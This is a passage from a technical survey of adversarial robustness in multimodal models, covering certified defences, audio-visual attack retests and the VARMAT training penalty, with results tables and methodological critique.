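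Noise does work on both inputs when they are camera images and lidar points. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to both, with a separate noise level $\sigma$ for each sensor, and takes the median output over many noisy copies. The guarantee weakens as $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ grows, where $u$ is the size of the change to the image divided by the image's $\sigma$, and $v$ is the same ratio for the lidar points.

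Adding more noise to a sensor's input lets the certificate cover a larger change to that input but hides more detail from the detector, much as drawing fewer elements does in MMCert. The experiments used the same noise level for both sensors, so they did not test this trade-off.

In a 2025 AAAI paper, Huang and colleagues used the method to certify detection of a car ahead as it turned or changed distance. They tested closely spaced positions and used the bound to cover those in between. In simulated scenes with turns of up to 30 degrees either way, they could guarantee a reasonably accurate box around the car in 53% of scenes for CLOCs, a camera–lidar detector, and in none for a camera-only or lidar-only detector. For turns of up to 20 degrees, however, they could guarantee one in every scene for the lidar-only detector and in only 69% for CLOCs.

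In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) give text and images separate budgets. The attacker may append a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) to the text and change the image by a limited $\ell_2$ distance. The defence runs a safety classifier on 10,000 copies of each post, adding Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replacing some tokens. The proof ranks the noisy copies by how much more likely the attack makes them, and assumes the classifier fails on those whose likelihood rises most. This ranking depends on text and image together, so separate certificates for text and image do not combine into a joint one.

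The method was tested on hateful memes whose image and text are each harmless alone. The average certified image radius was 3.99 when only the image could change and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. With an image change of 0.5 and three appended tokens, the method certified 36% to 38% of the memes, depending on the noise level. With five or more tokens, it certified almost none.

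These radii depend heavily on a very low threshold. The filter flags a post if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. With noise of standard deviation 1, a post that looks unsafe in half its copies gets an image radius of 3.9, whereas a majority rule would give it a radius of zero. The low threshold also makes the filter more likely to flag harmless posts.

Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert's sub-sampling on about 100 of these memes and could not certify any. When they kept half the elements of each modality, the model classified only 12% of sub-samples as unsafe on average. Keeping the full image and 20% of the text, or the reverse, did not help. A meme's hateful meaning often depends on a few words combined with one detail of the picture, and a sub-sample is likely to lose one or the other. MMCert works better when the evidence is spread over many frames or pixels.

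The comparison seems to have held MMCert to a much higher threshold, since an average of 12% is far above 0.0046%. This probably matters little for modified elements. When the defence keeps half of a modality, a single altered element affects half the sub-samples, more than enough to eliminate an average meme's unsafe votes. The lower threshold could change the result for appended tokens, because sub-samples without any of the new tokens keep their original votes.

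## An audio-visual retest with stronger attacks

Existing certificates cover only small changes, so most comparisons between defences still depend on attacks, and a stronger attack can change the ranking. In 2025, an independent group tested CRMT with an attack designed for sound and video, and CRMT-AT came second of five defences. The group also found that its own network relied mainly on vision, although CRMT's developers had found a preference for sound on the same dataset.

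### Does adding sound help?

The retest builds on the 2021 study by Tian and Xu, who asked whether adding sound to vision makes event recognition harder to fool. Their network received one video frame and six seconds of sound. A pre-trained ResNet18 processed the frame, and eight convolutional layers processed the raw sound wave. A linear classifier took the two concatenated feature vectors as input.

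On clean Kinetics-Sounds clips, adding sound to video raised accuracy from 66.1% to 72.4%. When the attacker could change the sound by up to 0.12, a one-step attack cut accuracy to 33.4% and PGD cut it to 6.2%, both far below the video-only network's accuracy. PGD on the video cut the combined network's accuracy to 1.9%, also far below the 36.0% of a sound-only network.

For joint attacks, the fair comparison is with a video-only network whose video is also attacked. The table gives accuracy under the one-step attack and the momentum variant of PGD, both of size 0.06 on each input.

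| Accuracy under attack (%) | Both inputs, one-step | Video only, one-step | Both inputs, momentum | Video only, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 15.4 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 8.1 | 18.7 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| AVE | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Tian and Xu concluded from the one-step results that combining the inputs sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. It helped only on MIT-MUSIC, and the stronger attack reversed that result.

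Robustness also depended on how the network combined its features. On MIT-MUSIC, adding the two feature vectors instead of concatenating them lowered accuracy under the one-step joint attack from 15.4% to 3.8%, a difference of 12 test videos. A linear classifier applied to the sum uses the same weights for both vectors, so their integration factors are equal for every pair of classes. Equal factors did not make this network robust, perhaps because the encoders still differed in sensitivity.

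### A defence that pushes sound and picture apart

Sound and picture in a clip usually show the same event, so an obvious defence is to train their features to be similar. Tian and Xu did the opposite, because they feared that similar features would lose the extra information that makes a second input useful. Their loss adds the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors to the usual classification loss:

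$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\varphi^a\cdot\varphi^v}{\|\varphi^a\|_2\,\|\varphi^v\|_2}$$

Training lowers the similarity while the classification loss keeps the classes distinct. They argue that this makes each modality's features form tighter clusters by class, which makes it harder for an attacker to push features out of their cluster. In the CRMT study, Yang and colleagues cite this defence as an example of aligning modalities, but it was meant to improve on alignment.

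A second component cleans up features that an attack may have altered. It stores clean feature vectors from training videos in a memory bank $M$ for each modality and approximates a new vector $\varphi$ by a combination of a few stored ones:

$$\min_\alpha\ \|\varphi-M\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

The last term keeps most of the coefficients in $\alpha$ at or near zero. The network then uses the average of the approximation $M\alpha$ and the original vector, which worked better than the approximation alone.

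The table compares the full defence to alignment and to PCL, an earlier defence for image classifiers that pulls each class into a tight cluster. All the attacks use momentum and have size 0.06.

| Accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds (%) | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Features aligned | 71.4 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
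| PCL | 64.5 | 63.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Full defence | 71.3 | 44.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, the full defence raised accuracy by 33.5 points under the audio attack but by only 6.4 under the video attack, and video was already the weaker input. Worst-modality accuracy rose from 9.6% to 16.0%, while the gap in accuracy between the two attacks grew from 1.6 points to 28.7. Alignment had slightly higher worst-modality accuracy, at 17.7%, although the full defence did better on MIT-MUSIC and AVE. PCL had the highest worst-modality accuracy, but its network relied almost entirely on video and lost eight points of clean accuracy.

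When Yang and colleagues tested the full defence on their own network, it again helped only against audio attacks, and accuracy under the video attack fell by four points. Audio was the weak input in that network, so worst-modality accuracy rose by 20 points.

### Consistency over time and agreement between inputs

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argued that earlier audio-visual tests used attacks designed for single images. Their own attacks exploit two properties of video with sound.

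One property is consistency over time. A clip of someone playing the guitar looks and sounds much the same from one second to the next. A perturbation fitted to a single moment may depend on a detail that another network does not use. To avoid this, the temporal attack targets features that stay stable throughout the clip. It also tests the perturbation on altered copies of the clip.

The other property is agreement between sound and picture, which can help a network compensate when one of them is disturbed. The misalignment attack is designed to make the two sets of features disagree as well as to cause a wrong prediction. In support of this idea, Zhang and colleagues compared four existing attacks and found that those that fooled more unfamiliar networks also left the features less similar. This is weak evidence, because any attack that pushes the features towards wrong classes might make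 them less similar as a side effect.

The retest used eight networks trained on Kinetics-Sounds, with different image and sound encoders and with features either added or concatenated. A one-step attack computed on one network fooled that network on 78.3% of clips and the other seven on an average of 31.7%. The two new attacks combined fooled the eight networks on an average of 95.2% of clips. When the attacker computed the perturbation on seven networks and used it against the eighth, each new attack succeeded on every clip, as did the combination. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can train similar networks.

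The perturbations also worked against a much larger system, VideoLLaMA2, which is a language model that takes video and sound. It failed on 74 of 100 clips altered by the combined attack, compared with 41 for the best earlier attack. But Zhang and colleagues do not state how large their perturbations were, so their success rates are not comparable with those in the earlier studies.

### How CRMT-AT ranked

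Zhang and colleagues compared the defences under the combined attack, giving the attacker full access to each network. The three methods based on adversarial training (standard adversarial training, CRMT-AT and their own defence) beat Tian and Xu's defence and mixup by 10.9 points. The pattern was similar in the CRMT study under joint PGD on Kinetics-Sounds, where standard adversarial training beat Tian and Xu's defence by 13.1 points and mixup by 18.0.

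Tian and Xu's defence did poorly against the misalignment attack, even though it had already trained the features to differ, which might have left the attack little to gain. This suggests that the attack did not need to break the agreement between inputs to succeed.

The new defence is a form of adversarial training that saves time by computing one perturbation for a whole stretch of the clip. It also varies the difficulty in cycles by changing how much of the clip the attack uses and how many fusion-layer connections the training switches off. Averaged over the eight networks, it beat the runner-up, CRMT-AT, by 2.28 points.

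This defence had an advantage over CRMT-AT because it trained on the same kinds of attack that the test used. Its lead of 2.28 points is small given that advantage. On MIT-MUSIC the lead was 2.2 points, or about three of roughly 137 test videos. CRMT-AT's second place is therefore good evidence that its gains on Kinetics-Sounds were not limited to the attacks its developers chose.

Zhang and colleagues give no exact figure for how much CRMT added to adversarial training, so its contribution there is less clear. On one of the eight networks, their best training schedule beat standard adversarial training by 5.2 points. If that gain is typical of their full method, CRMT-AT was about three points ahead of standard adversarial training, well below the 9.5 points that its developers reported under joint PGD. This estimate is rough because it combines one network's result with an average over eight.

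Some of that lead may also come from higher accuracy on clean clips, as it did in the original tests. The reported attack success rate counts every wrong prediction on an attacked clip, even if the network would have misclassified the clip without the attack. The retest does not give clean accuracy for each defence, so it cannot show how much of CRMT-AT's lead comes from resistance to attack.

### The preferred input depends on the network

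Before designing their attacks, Zhang and colleagues blanked out up to 30% of each clip's timeline. Accuracy fell 12.3 points more when they blanked out video than when they blanked out the same share of the sound, so they concluded that the network relied heavily on vision. But in the CRMT study, an ordinary network lost far more accuracy without any sound than without any video.

The two tests are not equivalent. A steady guitar note remains recognisable when a fifth of it is missing, so blanking out part of the sound may do little harm even to a network that relies on sound. Removing each input completely from the 2025 network would have been a clearer test. Still, a difference of 12.3 points is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for sound in the CRMT study.

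Differences in the encoders and their inputs may explain the reversal. Tian and Xu, whose single-input results also favoured vision, used a pre-trained image encoder and a sound encoder that had to learn from raw waveforms. Rebalancing studies usually treat the inputs more equally. *PDMP* (2026), for example, uses ResNet18 for both, but gives the sound encoder a spectrogram of the entire clip and the image encoder only three frames, so the sound covers more of the event. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) also uses three frames and trains both encoders on Kinetics-Sounds from scratch. The CRMT study did much the same.

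Zhang and colleagues found that vision dominated in their blanking test, but it is unclear which encoder handled each modality. They first describe the network as using VGG for the picture and AlexNet for the sound, but their later list of the eight networks assigns VGG or ResNet to the sound and AlexNet or ResNet to the picture. VGG is deeper than AlexNet and usually more accurate. If the first description is right, vision may have dominated because it had the better encoder, but if the roles were reversed, it dominated despite having the weaker one.

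The CRMT study tests the encoder's effect more directly. With ResNet18 encoders for both inputs, removing sound lowered accuracy by 41.3 points and removing video lowered it by 16.3. When Yang and colleagues replaced only the sound encoder with a transformer, the drops were 28.4 and 21.5 points. This change removed most of the difference in reliance on the two inputs, but it also lowered clean accuracy. CRMT training had reversed the preference for sound without changing either encoder.

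The data may still contribute. The CRMT study used 31 classes, while the two studies that favoured vision used 27 and shared an author, Chenliang Xu. But the CRMT results alone show that the preference can change on the same dataset, so designers have to measure both the preferred input and the weak one in each trained network.

### What a joint attack leaves out

The 2025 defence ranking covers only joint attacks on sound and picture, so it does not show which input was weakest after each defence. But a near-optimal joint attack is at least as strong as either single-modality attack with the same budget, so a defence's score in the joint test is a lower limit on its worst-modality accuracy.

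But defences with nearly the same accuracy under a joint attack can protect the individual inputs very differently. In Tian and Xu's one-step tests on Kinetics-Sounds, aligning the features gave 21.5% accuracy under the joint attack, and pushing them apart gave 21.6%. When only the sound was attacked, alignment gave 35.0% and pushing the features apart gave 52.4%. When only the video was attacked, alignment was slightly better, with 29.6% against 28.1%. CRMT-AT and the new defence could differ in the same way, and the joint results would not show it.

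A newer benchmark, *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), has a similar limitation because it always disturbs sound and picture together. It applies realistic disturbances at five levels of severity to Kinetics-Sounds and three other datasets. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks sound alone, which the retest does not, in three models that combine sound, video and language. These attacks degraded the models' answers even though the video and text were intact. The study does not compare CRMT with other defences, so the only single-modality results for CRMT-AT on Kinetics-Sounds are still its developers' own, in which audio remained the weaker input.

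## Penalising vulnerable inputs during adversarial training

VARMAT (Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training) estimates how vulnerable each input is during training and penalises that vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the audio-visual retest, posted the method in November 2025 and published it at AAAI in 2026. They tested it against single-modality and joint attacks. On a sentiment dataset, VARMAT made the weakest input more robust, while the robustness of the others held steady. Their ablations also suggest that aiming the training attack at the weakest input usually does more harm than good.

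### Scoring each input

VARMAT works on each modality's encoded features $z_m$ instead of the raw input. A small perturbation $\delta_m$ of those features changes the loss by roughly its dot product with the gradient:

$$L(z+\delta)\approx L(z)+\sum_m\delta_m\cdot\nabla_{z_m}L$$

The attacker gains most by pushing along the gradient, where the dot product equals the length of the perturbation times the length of the gradient. Each modality's budget is a fraction $\lambda$ of its feature length, multiplied by a share $w_m$, and the shares add up to 1. The best attack therefore raises the loss by about

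$$\Delta L\approx\lambda\sum_m w_m v_m,\qquad v_m=\|\nabla_{z_m}L\|\,\|z_m\|$$

The product $v_m$ is the vulnerability score. It includes the feature length only because the budget grows with that length. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all modalities.

The score $v_m$ resembles the vulnerability indicator $\eta$ from the CRMT bound, but $\eta$ bounds the effect of any change to the raw input, whereas $v_m$ is a slope at one example and leaves out the encoder.

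### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose three modalities have scores of 6, 3 and 1. An attacker who gives each a third of the budget raises the loss by $3.33\lambda$. Dividing the budget in proportion to the scores raises it by $4.6\lambda$. In general, the proportional attack achieves

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_m v_m^2}{\sum_m v_m}=\lambda\left(\bar v+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar v}\right)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average score and $\lambda\bar v$ is what the even attack achieves. The advantage grows with the spread of the scores and disappears when all modalities are equally vulnerable.

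By this formula, the attacker should perturb only the most vulnerable modality, which would raise the loss by $6\lambda$. But the formula holds only for small perturbations, and a large perturbation of one modality may bring diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues use a softmax with an adjustable temperature to control how concentrated the attack is. At the temperature used in their tests, the shares in the example are 52%, 29% and 19%, and the loss rises by $4.2\lambda$.

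In the experiments, the weighted attack did at least as much damage as the even one to every network. How the attack was divided among the inputs often mattered more than how many steps it took. On sentiment data, a single weighted step did more damage than ten steps of evenly divided PGD to seven of the eight adversarially trained networks. One of them kept 61.7% accuracy under the ten even steps but only 56.3% under the single weighted step.

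### From a targeted attack to a penalty

An obvious defence is to train on the weighted attack. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because many fast training methods reuse perturbations from earlier epochs (passes through the training data), and a budget that keeps moving between modalities would disrupt that. VARMAT keeps the even attack and adds a penalty:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{z_m}L\|$$

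Each training step has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient for each modality on the clean features, and add up the gradient lengths to get the penalty.
2. Attack all modalities in one step, giving each an equal share of the budget.
3. Update the network to lower the loss on the attacked features plus the penalty.

The penalty leaves out the feature length, although the score includes it. If the penalty included this length, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking its features towards zero, which would leave them with little information.

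Without the feature length, however, the penalty may fall most heavily on a less vulnerable modality. For example, text with a gradient of length 3 and features of length 2 has a score of 6, while video with a gradient of length 1 and features of length 10 has a score of 10. Video is more vulnerable, but text accounts for three quarters of the penalty. The network can also lower the penalty without becoming more robust, by doubling its features and halving the weights applied to them. This halves the gradient but doubles the attacker's budget.

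Ordinary adversarial training already penalises gradients to some extent. With $M$ modalities and equal shares, the loss on attacked features is approximately

$$L(z)+\sum_m\frac{\lambda\|z_m\|}{M}\,\|\nabla_{z_m}L\|$$

VARMAT adds $\beta$ to each multiplier, which has about the same effect as extending every training attack by a fixed length $\beta$. Some of its benefit may therefore come from stronger training in general. This matters because the training attacks used $\lambda=0.01$, far below the 0.2 and 0.5 used in the tests. A comparison with ordinary adversarial training at a larger $\lambda$ would help show how much of the benefit comes from stronger training.

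### Data, network and training methods

The three datasets come from the benchmark collection *MultiBench* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). CMU-MOSEI, which is related to CMU-MOSI but larger, has 22,777 video segments of people giving opinions, with sentiment labels. UR-FUNNY has 16,514 segments of TED talks, and the network classifies each as humorous or not. Both datasets include text, video and audio. AV-MNIST pairs 70,000 images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits.

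The network is HighMMT, which Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) described in *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer*. It encodes the modalities with shared layers, then lets each pair exchange information before a linear layer makes the prediction. This is a form of middle fusion.

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to four fast versions of adversarial training, which all save time by using one-step attacks. FGSM-RS starts each attack from a random perturbation. FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP use perturbations from earlier epochs to guide the attack. FGSM-PCO does this too, and adds a loss that helps a network recover if it has overfitted to one-step attacks.

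An example counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. This means an attack can't appear to improve accuracy, the way one did in the 2021 test of full adversarial training on CMU-MOSI.

### Accuracy under attack

The table gives results at $\lambda=0.5$. Each cell shows accuracy without the penalty, then with it.

| Training method | Clean (%) | Even PGD (%) | Weighted PGD (%) |
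|---|---|---|---|
| **CMU-MOSEI** | | | |
| FGSM-RS | 78.83 → 79.15 | 55.76 → 68.49 | 55.12 → 64.91 |
| FGSM-EP | 79.09 → 78.07 | 63.77 → 68.58 | 58.86 → 65.00 |
| FGSM-MEP | 78.70 → 79.30 | 63.79 → 67.46 | 58.65 → 64.20 |
| FGSM-PCO | 79.26 → 78.72 | 61.73 → 65.58 | 53.63 → 58.15 |
| **UR-FUNNY** | | | |
| FGSM-RS | 65.69 → 63.80 | 40.45 → 56.43 | 38.19 → 53.97 |
| FGSM-EP | 64.27 → 62.76 | 49.43 → 57.18 | 47.73 → 54.54 |
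| FGSM-MEP | 63.80 → 63.33 | 46.50 → 54.25 | 44.52 → 52.36 |
| FGSM-PCO | 62.48 → 63.89 | 41.21 → 59.55 | 35.82 → 58.03 |

The penalty improved robustness in every comparison, and clean accuracy never fell by more than two points. The gains were much smaller under weaker attacks. On CMU-MOSEI with $\lambda=0.2$, the penalty added 1.1 to 3.6 points under even PGD.

On AV-MNIST, robustness stayed very low. The best result under the even PGD attack came from FGSM-EP, where accuracy under attack rose from 0.35% to 11.08% but clean accuracy fell from 67.72% to 62.16%. A network that always named the same digit would score about 10%, with or without an attack.

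The abstract reports robustness improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on the three datasets. These are percentage points, and each is the largest difference found on that dataset, from a different combination of training method and attack. On CMU-MOSEI, the improvement under even PGD was 12.73 points with FGSM-RS but only 3.7 to 4.8 with the other three methods.

CMU-MOSEI is also a weak test of robustness if most segments share one label. *Multi-task Learning for Multi-modal Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2019) counted 3,281 non-negative segments among 4,625 in the test set, so a network that always predicted non-negative would score 71% under any attack. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they divided the labels. Their networks score above 71% on clean data, so they do not always give the same answer, but a bias towards the more common label could still keep many segments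 correctly classified under attack. Separate robustness figures for each class would show how much this matters.

The attack might also have lowered accuracy further with larger steps. Each of the ten PGD steps was a tenth of the budget long, so an attack that starts from the clean features can use the whole budget only if every step points the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether VARMAT protected the weakest modality by using PGD to attack one modality at a time on CMU-MOSEI. At the attack size they used, VARMAT substantially raised accuracy for the most vulnerable modalities, while accuracy for the others held steady.

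It did not make the inputs equally vulnerable, though. Weighted PGD still lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.4 points more than even PGD, whereas the two attacks would be the same if the inputs were equally vulnerable. With FGSM-RS, the gap between the two attacks grew from 0.6 points to 3.6.

### Where to direct the training

The ablations on CMU-MOSEI compare several ways to focus training on vulnerable inputs. All scores are for even PGD on all three modalities at $\lambda=0.5$.

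| Accuracy under PGD (%) | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attack, no penalty | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Attack on video only | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
| Attack budget reallocated each epoch | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
| Penalty on the most vulnerable modality only | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
| Penalty on every modality (VARMAT) | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

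Video was the most vulnerable modality in the undefended network. With three of the four methods, training against attacks on video alone gave less protection than training against the even attack, while the fourth, FGSM-PCO, gained 3.3 points. The three losses fit the camera–lidar experiments, where training against attacks on one sensor often made the other easier to attack. The ablation does not report attacks on each modality separately, so it is unclear whether text or audio became the new weak point.

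Reallocating the budget each epoch gave worse results than the even attack with all four methods, and FGSM-EP lost 46 points. Zhang and colleagues had expected a conflict with methods that reuse earlier perturbations, but this cannot fully explain the losses, because FGSM-RS lost 20 points and, by their account, does not use information from earlier epochs. Perhaps the attack kept moving to whichever modality was weakest at the time, and the network lost its protection on the others.

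Penalising only the most vulnerable modality improved results by 1.4 to 6.9 points over no penalty, and penalising every modality added another 1.8 to 5.9 points. The full penalty has more terms, so if $\beta$ was the same in both cases, part of its advantage may come from being stronger overall.

### The most vulnerable input is probably not the preferred one

Models trained on CMU-MOSEI usually rely on text. Liang and colleagues, who developed HighMMT, note that language dominates predictions on this dataset. In *Cross-Modality Gated Attention Fusion for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2022), removing text lowered a different network's seven-way accuracy from 53.0% to 45.1%, while removing either video or audio lowered it only to 52.8%. In *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction* (2026), every combination of inputs that included text did better than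 audio, video or both together.

Zhang and colleagues do not report removing each input from their network, so it is not certain which input it relies on most. If it, too, relies mostly on text, its most vulnerable input is one it hardly uses.

A late-fusion example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Both modalities have an integration factor of 1. The text features have length 4 and a margin of 3, while the video features have length 10 and a margin of only 0.5, because most of their length is unrelated to the class. The network's lead is 3.5, nearly all of it from text. An attack that may change features by half their length can shift the lead by 2 through text, which is too little to change the prediction, or by 5 through video, which is enough.

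In such a network, rebalancing would increase reliance on the input easiest to attack. Training that protects only the preferred input could also leave that input vulnerable. In *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022) trained five sentiment networks with missing or noisy language features. Before this training, adding noise to the language features of 30% of CMU-MOSEI test segments lowered one network's F1 score by 8.4 points; afterwards, it lowered the score by only 0.2. They added noise only to language, so these tests cannot show whether the networks became more sensitive to noise in video or audio.

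### A penalty that only appeared to work

Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty they had rejected, which multiplies each gradient length by the feature length. Under the feature attack, it looked better than VARMAT with every training method, and accuracy was close to accuracy on clean data. They then attacked the network's inputs instead of the encoded features, with $\lambda=0.1$.

| Accuracy under PGD on CMU-MOSEI (%) | Features attacked ($\lambda=0.5$), rejected penalty | Features attacked ($\lambda=0.5$), VARMAT | Inputs attacked ($\lambda=0.1$), rejected penalty | Inputs attacked ($\lambda=0.1$), VARMAT |
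|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83 | 68.49 | 7.15 | 9.58 |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52 | 68.58 | 29.51 | 50.03 |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31 | 67.46 | 13.74 | 39.33 |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80 | 65.58 | 2.76 | 53.67 |

The rejected penalty had mostly trained the network to resist attacks on its features. The budget for these attacks is a fraction of the feature length, so shrinking the features also shrinks the perturbations the attacker can make. Training cannot shrink the budget for an attack on the inputs.

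The test also raises doubts about VARMAT. Its largest gain on CMU-MOSEI came with FGSM-RS, but that network kept only 9.6% accuracy when the attack targeted the inputs instead of the features. Of the four VARMAT networks, the one trained with FGSM-PCO had the lowest accuracy under the feature attack but the highest under the input attack. A network's accuracy under feature attacks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under input attacks.

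Zhang and colleagues warn that the input attack may produce values outside the natural range of a modality, so it may overstate the danger. The attack also alters extracted features rather than a real recording. *RePercENT* (2026) notes that the MultiBench version of CMU-MOSEI supplies features that other software has already extracted, such as word vectors, facial measurements and acoustic measurements. An attacker who alters the video itself would need the change to carry through to those features.

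The input test does not include networks trained without either penalty, so it is unknown whether VARMAT still has an advantage over ordinary adversarial training when the attack targets the inputs instead of the features.
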